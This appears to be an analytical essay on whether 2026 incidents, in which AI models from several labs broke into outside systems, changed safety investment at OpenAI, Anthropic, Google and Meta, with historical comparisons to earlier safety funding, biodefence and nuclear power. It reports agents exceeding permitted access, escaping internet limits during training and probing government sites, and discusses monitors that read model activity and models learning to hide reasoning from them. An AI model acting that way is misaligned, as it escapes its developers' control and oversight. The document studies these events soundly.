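OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff, computing power or time to safety work after their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. OpenAI's first restrictions came so soon after it discovered the Hugging Face break-in that little else could explain them. Anthropic took its largest steps months later, when it had several other reasons to act. Neither company appears to have said how much money it moved. Most of the measures that outsiders can count concern security and monitoring.

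Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models during tests of hacking ability. At all four companies, models took actions that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. By the end of November these actions had caused no significant harm, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

Before the 2026 incidents, models that ignored their limits were mostly a topic of debate among researchers. The incidents made them a named threat within a few weeks. Comparing what the companies invested in safety before and after is an imperfect test of whether such a threat changes investment, because faster AI progress, a staff petition, the White House accord and Anthropic's share sale came in the same months, and any of these could have had a similar effect.

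### What moved, and when

The table lists the main changes. OpenAI described most of its changes in posts covered by Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Amodei described most of Anthropic's in his November essay, which Mathur reports on in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

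| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Shut down a service used for training, then restored it with restrictions | Security |
| Week after 7 August | OpenAI | Cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2% | Security |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Paused RL training on models intended for release for two weeks | Security and monitoring |
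| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Added monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers | Monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Kept its largest planned RL run on hold | Security, monitoring and alignment |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier RL tasks for several weeks | Security |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused more training and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Security and alignment |
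| Disclosed 26 October | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical staff and began moving over 100 more | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |

OpenAI shut down the training service on the day it found that its agents had compromised its research systems. It also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later let some of this work resume after checking each case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Astra played no part in the break-in and that the company had no evidence of Astra's critical hacking ability until 7 August. The July restrictions are therefore the best evidence that an incident, by itself,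 changed what a developer did.

The measures that OpenAI announced in August are harder to attribute, because the company cited both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons. The strictest controls applied to Astra and other work related to hacking.

OpenAI announced a second pause in September, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got past the limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. Whichever is right, OpenAI had twice stopped work within weeks of discovering that its agents had exceeded their permitted access. It then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training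 company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic responded more slowly. Constantin reports that in mid-August, after disclosing its own break-ins, the company said it did not need to slow down. By the end of the month it had paused some RL work. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and by 26 October Anthropic had decided to delay its next model.

Amodei wrote that the first "dozens" of transferred employees came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). The next group includes some senior technical team leaders. These transfers are more informative than a hiring announcement, because a growing company can hire safety researchers without taking anyone off other work.

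Three more figures have circulated second-hand. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, and Mark Chen, its head of research, reportedly said that 5 to 10 percent of its computing power had shifted to safety. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers in August. The first two figures appear in neither Help Net Security's account nor OpenAI's newsletter on the August changes. Amodei's "dozens" may include some of the 150 engineers. All three figures are useful only for rough comparisons.

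### How large were the shifts?

The 20 percent increase in computing power from monitoring applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, and it varies by type of work. If monitored work used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 5 percent to the total, or 10 percent if it used half.

Chen's reported figure covers the same range, so monitoring could account for the whole 5 to 10 percent even if alignment researchers received no extra chips. It is also unclear whether he meant a share of all OpenAI's computing power or only of what its researchers use.

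OpenAI published better figures on what happened to the chips it took from Astra. In the week after 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. For these figures to be consistent, Astra-class models must have had about a quarter of the chips in the analysis. Out of every 100 chips, Astra-class models lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so total use fell by only about 2 percent.

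OpenAI concluded that computing power remains valuable under new controls and is moved to other uses. Some of the 13 chips may have gone to alignment research and others to making different models more capable. A company can impose a costly restriction on one model without giving any resources to safety research.

Other OpenAI figures suggest that research continued at a high rate. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, the month the company announced its pause. By the middle of that month, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Before June, they had done less work than people. More experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress, and some may have been about safety. But OpenAI was right to tell readers that it had not paused all research, training or products.

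Anthropic's transfers are small compared with its total workforce, which was about 5,300 at the end of September. A hundred people are just under 2 percent of that. If "dozens" means between 24 and 96, the two groups together make up at least 2.3 to 3.7 percent. If the 150 product engineers were a separate group, the total would be about 5 to 6.5 percent. The transfers must be a larger share of technical staff, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many technical staff it has. Converting a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers into a number of people would require knowing how many it has.

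The delay may have set Anthropic back more than the transfers did. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But a company that postpones pretraining can use the time and chips to improve its existing models, so it doesn't necessarily lose six weeks of progress.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time its researchers won't use the model to make future models more capable, though they can use it for safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, with a minimum of 60 to 90 days.

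### Security, alignment or evaluation?

The incidents exposed failures of monitoring, alignment and security, but security improved fastest. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened its network restrictions and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Engineers can make such changes in days or weeks, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to make a model reliably stay within its limits.

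Much of Anthropic's work is also security. The company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is a poor measure of the work involved, because AI now finds such flaws quickly. Amodei says companies across the industry are finding them on a similar scale.

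Some of this security work responds to a different threat from the one the incidents revealed. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the training delay was meant to protect its models' weights from theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. Guarding them protects against hackers and foreign governments, and may also stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, but it doesn't make the model less likely to try. Amodei later said the delay was also meant to give time to improve alignment.

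Both companies also expanded their alignment work but gave no figures. OpenAI is training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and limits, and is improving the systems that score their behaviour during training. Anthropic is improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Before adopting a new training method, it also assesses whether the method would make a model harder to monitor.

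Alignment researchers seem to have gained priority at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that a shortage of chips held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas in 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into its new secure environments. Moving early is valuable while other teams cannot run their experiments, but it does not show how many chips the safety researchers received.

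The incidents may have temporarily reduced investment in evaluations. Most of them happened during evaluations, so the companies stopped some. In August a significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests. Stopping an unsafe test is sensible, but it also delays finding out what a model can do. The number of completed evaluations could therefore fall even as a company becomes more careful.

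OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Reading a model's internal activity uses the same kind of methods as interpretability, but neither company said how much it invests in interpretability research.

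This monitoring may become less effective as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning because they assume it has little incentive to hide anything there if nobody rewards or punishes what it writes. He thinks models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. If he is right, a developer could keep using a fifth of its monitored computing power for monitoring and get less protection every year.

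### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have said less than OpenAI and Anthropic about what they changed. If a break-in were enough to make a developer slow down, all four should have reacted in much the same way. The disclosure dates below come from KTVU.

| Company | Disclosed | What it changed afterwards | What it released afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Paused training, added monitoring and isolated research systems | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
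| Anthropic | 30 July | Transferred staff, delayed pretraining and held back some newer models | Opus 5.5 in September; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |
| Meta | 5 August | Delayed a Muse model | Muse Glimmer, 10 August |
| Google | 18 September | No comparable measures apparent | Four Gemini 4 models, from mid-October to 18 November |

Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had given its Muse model internet access during tests by Irregular, a security company. Hindustan Times reported that Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, five days later. In September, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta doesn't appear to have said how long the delay was or whether it moved any staff to safety work.

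Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals, notes that Google then released four frontier models in about five weeks. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

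Google had probably done much of the work on these releases before September, so they don't show that it sped up while its rivals were pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models. The four companies differed mainly in what they announced about training and staff, and companies choose what to announce. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety, so it has a stronger reason than Google to publicise a transfer of 100 employees.

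Differences between the incidents could also explain the responses. OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face, so OpenAI had to repair its systems whatever it thought about AI safety. Meta could treat its incident as a contractor's mistake. Anthropic's response is harder to explain this way because, as far as outsiders can tell, its break-ins were no more damaging than Google's.

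Anthropic's disclosure suggests that one company's incident can lead a rival to look for problems of its own. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. A review that large is itself an investment in safety, and the timing makes it likely that OpenAI's incident prompted it or at least made it more urgent.

### Other reasons to slow down

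Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's training delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full passage, in which he also rules out "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". Taken alone, his statement seems to establish that the summer's incidents did not cause the delay.

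But two months earlier, Amodei had named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two things that convinced him AI companies must slow down. He warned that a more capable swarm of agents could cause catastrophic damage, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. The two statements are compatible if the November one means only that no new or undisclosed breach at Anthropic had forced the delay. Without that assurance, investors and customers would have wondered whether someone had stolen Anthropic's weights. The summer's incidents could still have led Anthropic to raise the standard its next model had to meet.

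Amodei's other reason in September was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. On 5 November, METR reported supporting evidence from inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic had decided on the delay before the report, but its managers already had access to the underlying data. This progress would have given them a reason to do more safety work even if no model had broken into anything.

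Anthropic had also slowed down before the summer by holding Claude Mythos back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This delay was longer than the one after the incidents, but the two aren't equivalent, since the first postponed a release and the second a training run. The first still shows that a dangerous test result can hold up a model without an accident.

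OpenAI had another reason. According to thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi suspects this mattered more than the break-in. But Axios reports that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Both accounts could be true if the break-in made managers take seriously a problem that was also appearing in their own tests.

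Pressure from staff is another possible cause, but it's closely tied to the incidents. More than 1,200 employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition by the end of July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, and Pachocki signed it, so the company's leaders weren't simply giving in to their employees. Because people at Google and Meta also signed, the petition alone doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic announced more than those companies did. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, too late to have influenced OpenAI's measures in August.

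Anthropic's share sale is a weaker explanation than its timing suggests. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later, so it could not have increased the proceeds. Investors had already read about the delay in the prospectus, where Anthropic listed it as a risk and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

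Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay came out, but the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the essay or the delay. Tech Trenches points out that a major stock index was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so funds that follow the index had to buy the shares. In the longer term, shareholders may make such delays harder. Scripps News notes that Anthropic now has to meet Wall Street's expectations while maintaining its safety values, and that Amodei described the setbacks to its launches as "costly delays".

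New laws and political agreements can explain even less of the timing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the White House accord on 29 September, weeks after OpenAI's first pauses. The accord may have influenced Anthropic's later steps, since a company that has promised internal controls and outside audits needs people to carry them out. The prospect of stricter rules could also have mattered by November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

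Anthropic may have found it easier to delay partly because an incident had already slowed OpenAI. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's post, the commenter RogerDearnaley pointed out that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. He also thought Chinese companies were falling behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing much ground to OpenAI or the Chinese companies. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm finds restraint easier when its competitor is also restrained.

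### Is the slowdown marketing?

Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer, argues that Anthropic's pause is impossible to check. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start training. During the pause, Anthropic released the products it needed to sell. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and was using its chips to refine them, as it would have done anyway.

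The objection about chips is a good one, because OpenAI's figures show how easily a company can redirect them. But Anthropic probably did not invent the delay. The company disclosed it in a prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, and Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did move something. A false claim would also have been risky because the staff working on the next model would know, and one commenter on LessWrong expected that someone would blow the whistle.

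The newsletter also points out that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear close to product launches and fundraising. Amodei's September essay came ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay came eleven days after the share listing. The author admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. Coincidence is a reasonable explanation because Anthropic had so many events that autumn. Between 22 September and 19 November, no day was more than 17 days from a model launch, the publication of the prospectus or the listing.

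Other critics think the companies want regulation that protects them from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established developers can afford audits and evaluators, while the same requirements could ruin a newcomer. It adds that racing is expensive and companies such as OpenAI lose a lot of money, so an agreed slowdown would let them spend less without fear of being overtaken. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei's November proposals, saying that rules aimed only at frontier developers would let the current leaders write them and that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulators.

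This criticism applies better to the proposed laws than to what Anthropic did alone. A company that delays its own training while its competitors continue gives them an advantage, whereas a cartel benefits its members. Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a company trying to catch up would eventually face the same costs with less money.

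Amodei's position on other rules also fits poorly with the critics' argument. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports with approval that Amodei opposes using a federal law to block stricter state laws and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

Anthropic's lobbying was less consistent. Tech Trenches reports that in October, journalists obtained a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could have asked a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic employee said the company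 would revise the part about state laws. Amodei's November proposals may therefore reflect a genuine change of position, a response to criticism, or both.

After building its new monitoring system, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal serves OpenAI's interests, since it already pays for such monitoring and the rule would mainly burden competitors that don't. But the rule could still increase safety investment, because Google and Meta would have to pay for monitoring whether or not they had chosen to after their own incidents.

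## What safety work gets funded without a pressing rival or threat?

Alignment and interpretability research began long before the break-ins of 2026. Charities, governments and some company founders funded it because they expected AI to become dangerous later, but they spent little compared with what developers spent on building models. There was usually some rival even then, and fear of one helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. A threat can bring in money much faster, but examples from biodefence and nuclear power suggest that the funding lasts only if there is a reason other than fear to continue it.

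### The first safety budgets

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, both small non-profits, did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them that year. The table shows how spending grew.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
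|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | $1.75 million | $3.28 million | $6.56 million | $10.5 million |
| Of which AI companies | $0 | $0.7 million | $1.6 million | $2.1 million |

These estimates cover only organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines. The company figures are especially rough because they rest on conversations about how much time individual researchers gave to safety, and on an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind probably had three or four full-time safety researchers, while OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. Several researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from non-profits or universities, where they cost much less, so part of the growth came from paying the same people more.

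No AI system had caused a disaster in those years. The growth followed *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams to receive about $7 million from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), which reproduces the announcement, mentions rapid industry investment in AI. The donors were therefore reacting to progress in the field, but didn't need an accident to persuade them.

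Open Philanthropy later became one of the field's main funders. According to *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, its yearly grants for AI rose by an average of about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, adjusted for inflation. The amounts varied widely, partly because the foundation often paid for several years at once. An argument about a future danger was enough to start a research field and keep it growing, although the whole field cost less in 2016 than one large AI training run does now.

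### The rival behind OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had a specific rival in mind, Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" for the new laboratory. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Email Archives* compiles these messages, which became public through the lawsuit between the two men and through OpenAI's own posts.

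Rivals' spending clearly affected how much money OpenAI's founders tried to raise. Altman and Greg Brockman planned to start with $100 million, but Musk thought this would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending and wanted to announce $1 billion. Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million, according to an OpenAI post described in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Together these gifts came to roughly a seventh of the $1 billion.

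Competition also raised salaries. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to his new staff. OpenAI had offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, and the day after the launch it gave each of them another $100,000. Two months later Musk told Brockman to offer new recruits even more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

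OpenAI spent little on safety research at first. If it had at most one and a half safety researchers at the end of 2016, they cost no more than about $450,000 a year, using AI Impacts' assumption about the cost per researcher. That is less than the pay rise for five founding employees. A year is a short time to judge a new laboratory, and AI systems could do much less harm then. But within that year, fear of DeepMind had changed OpenAI's fundraising and pay, while its safety mission had led to only one or two safety research jobs.

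The founding of OpenAI may also have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. One commenter on the email archive argues that Musk turned DeepMind's largely uncontested project into a race. Another suspects he would have found another reason to start his own laboratory. The emails don't show who is right, since the founders were also trying to persuade one another and to recruit. Ilya Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing all of OpenAI's research was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and that it should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI.

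Even a donor without commercial interests helped fund the race to build more capable AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, almost as much per year as AI Impacts had forecast for the entire safety field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. The foundation mainly wanted influence over OpenAI. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he would oversee safety and governance with another member and encourage alignment research.

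Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, an organisation that built AI would matter far more than one that only studied its risks. Personal ties may also have helped. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. The grant shows why it is hard to find safety funding unaffected by rivalry. A donor who wants safety research to influence the most advanced AI has a reason to support one of the competitors.

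### Interpretability and evaluations

Frontier developers test their models for hacking and biological weapons capabilities at set points in their schedules. OpenAI, for example, has to run these tests on its major models to apply its own safety framework. Interpretability research has had no comparable deadline, because a company can release a model without understanding what happens inside it.

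Chris Olah started one of the first systematic interpretability programmes at Google, continued it at OpenAI, and then co-founded Anthropic, which made interpretability central to its research before it had a product. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that researchers first looked for single neurons, the small computing units of a model, that responded to one recognisable thing. In image models they found, for example, a car detector that checked for wheels underneath.

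Most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons that each matched one concept. They found over 30 million such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though even a small model may contain a billion or more. More recently, they have traced how concepts activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

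None of this work showed whether a company's next model could help someone build a weapon. A manager who paid only for research on named threats would have had little reason to support it in 2021. Anthropic has since tried a more practical use, in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and several other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

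Amodei argued for more investment mainly because of the pace of AI progress. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but that might be too late. Anthropic therefore set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

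He also explained that interpretability lacks a named threat of its own because nobody can look inside a model and catch it planning to deceive people. The case for worrying about deception therefore remains partly theoretical and persuades only some people. As a result, interpretability could stay underfunded because funders lack the evidence it is supposed to provide.

The essay does use rivals as an argument. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who didn't want this should invest more in the research themselves. He also hoped that a lead of one or two years over China would give the research time to mature. There is no public record that Google DeepMind or OpenAI spent more on interpretability as a result.

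The developers don't publish how many people work on interpretability or evaluations, so charitable grants provide the best comparison. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by subject. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68 percent of the $28 million granted in 2024, up to the time of the analysis. The rest went to interpretability and all other technical research. Grants for everything except evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

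The trend is striking, but the data are weak. The analysis took a few hours, classified most grants by name alone and relied on projections for part of 2024. One large multi-year grant can also make the year it was awarded look exceptional. Most of the evaluation money came from a single call for proposals on language model benchmarks.

A lack of staff may also explain the fall. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the foundation had too few people to assess grant proposals and had trouble hiring more. It had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If staff time was the main limit, running evaluations programmes could have left its few grantmakers too little time for other research, even though the foundation had plenty of money.

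AI companies have funded both model testing and alignment research. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint fund of about $10 million with several charities, mainly for new ways to test models. Two months later OpenAI offered another $10 million for alignment research, including interpretability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the rest of the joint fund will go to narrowly defined projects on "urgent bottlenecks". That wording favours problems already identified over open-ended research.

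By 2026 the two fields had moved closer together. The monitoring that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in reads a model's internal activity, and one of the outside assessors it chose that November, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability. The break-in created a practical use for methods that researchers had developed without an incident to prompt them. If companies had waited for the break-in before funding the basic research, those methods would probably not have been ready.

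### A company without products

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a developer has no customers to lose. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. At its launch, the founders said their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

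SSI raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, drawing on The Economist). Nvidia then invested another $5 billion, bringing total reported funding to $8 billion. A company can therefore raise billions of dollars on a promise of safety without selling anything.

How much of SSI's funding pays for safety research is unknown. SSI doesn't appear to have published a safety framework, a body of research or a breakdown of its spending, and the Future of Life Institute's index doesn't grade it. If 1 percent of its funding went to alignment, that would be $80 million, many times what the whole field spent in 2016. But SSI might operate much like any other developer if most of the money pays for chips to train more capable models.

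Secrecy is fairly common among "neolabs", the research companies that well-known AI scientists have recently founded. Singh reports that 29 of them raised $23 billion over two years and that only slightly more than half had published any code. Customers and outside testers find some of the mistakes that established developers make. A company that releases nothing avoids the pressure of launch dates, but outsiders can't test its work.

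SSI avoids competing over current products, but it still competes for researchers and chips, and its investors presumably expect it to reach superintelligence before someone else makes its work worthless. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, the prize for finishing first makes developers careless, and a company with a single, enormous product depends on that prize more than one with steady sales does. Sutskever also helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, so even if SSI proved unusually careful, the reason might be its founder's convictions rather than its lack of products.

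### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a better-documented example of funding from before the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million. Besides the British government, its backers include Canadian and Australian institutions, several charities, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

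The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first call drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects, at an average of roughly £450,000 each. Funding all 101 at that average would have cost about £45 million. Some applications may not have deserved money, but good projects seem to have been less scarce than Favaloro found at Open Philanthropy.

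Much of the work has little connection to any company's next release. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and two Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that checks its own hypotheses and has little ability to act independently. Even if this work succeeds, it may take years to become useful.

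OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives two reasons: independent researchers can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans, and someone needs to do so in case today's methods stop working as AI becomes more powerful. Neither reason involves a rival or an incident. The money let the fund support more projects but gave OpenAI no say in choosing them.

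Competition may still have played some part. Anthropic was among the first backers in July 2025, and OpenAI joined seven months later. The UK government announced OpenAI's contribution in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* at an international AI summit in India, where a company gains from appearing responsible. The government presented alignment research as a way to build public trust and thereby speed up AI adoption. The fund is therefore a baseline for investment without a recent accident, though its backers still had reputations to consider.

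OpenAI's contribution equalled 0.15 percent of the estimated $5 billion that the company spent on research and development computing in 2024. The entire fund was less than half a percent of what SSI has raised. OpenAI also pays for alignment research by its own staff, but the grant gives some idea of how much a developer will contribute to long-term research by outsiders when nothing has gone wrong.

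In February the government promised to open a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, but the summer's incidents didn't bring an immediate one. By 13 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the institute was saying on the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The page gives no reason, and the institute may have decided this before the break-in. Companies were spending heavily on security and monitoring while one of the largest funds for independent alignment research was closed to new applicants.

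### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Funding prompted by a threat may disappear once people stop worrying. A well-known test is the United States after the anthrax attacks of September and October 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

Federal spending on civilian biodefence was roughly half a billion dollars in the 2001 financial year, which ended before the first death from the anthrax letters. It rose to about $4 billion in 2002 and was mostly between $5 billion and $8 billion a year from 2004 to 2012, according to tallies that researchers at the Center for Biosecurity in Baltimore published in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. The attacks of 11 September came in the same weeks as the letters, so the letters were not the only cause of the increase.

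Biodefence spending stayed at about ten times its old level for a decade, although nobody repeated the attack. Congress helped sustain it in 2004 by setting aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Manufacturers could invest in these products because they knew the government would have money to buy them. By 2012, about 90 percent of the biodefence budget went to work that also served other purposes, such as preparing for natural epidemics.

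Less visible preparations had more trouble keeping their funding. Federal grants to help hospitals prepare for emergencies fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $255 million in 2014. Hospitals have to train staff and replace supplies every year, and if they are never attacked, the money can seem wasted. AI monitoring has a similar weakness because its costs recur for as long as models run, and people can take a year without an incident as proof either that monitoring works or that it is unnecessary.

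### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants and raise their standards. INPO still exists, and around 2010 it had roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $100 million a year, funded by the companies it inspects.

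The plants' record improved over the same period. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the mid-1990s it had about one. Reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. The government also tightened regulation after the accident, and better operators bought some of the weaker plants, so INPO wasn't responsible for all of the improvement.

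In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO survived because each company knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The law reinforced this shared interest by requiring all operators to contribute if an accident at one plant caused more damage than its insurance covered.

INPO could also pressure careless members. It graded each plant and showed the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor grade was embarrassing. The industry's insurer required membership and considered the grades when setting premiums. Safety was often profitable too, since a reactor that shuts down less often sells more electricity. These incentives continued long after the fear that followed the 1979 accident had faded.

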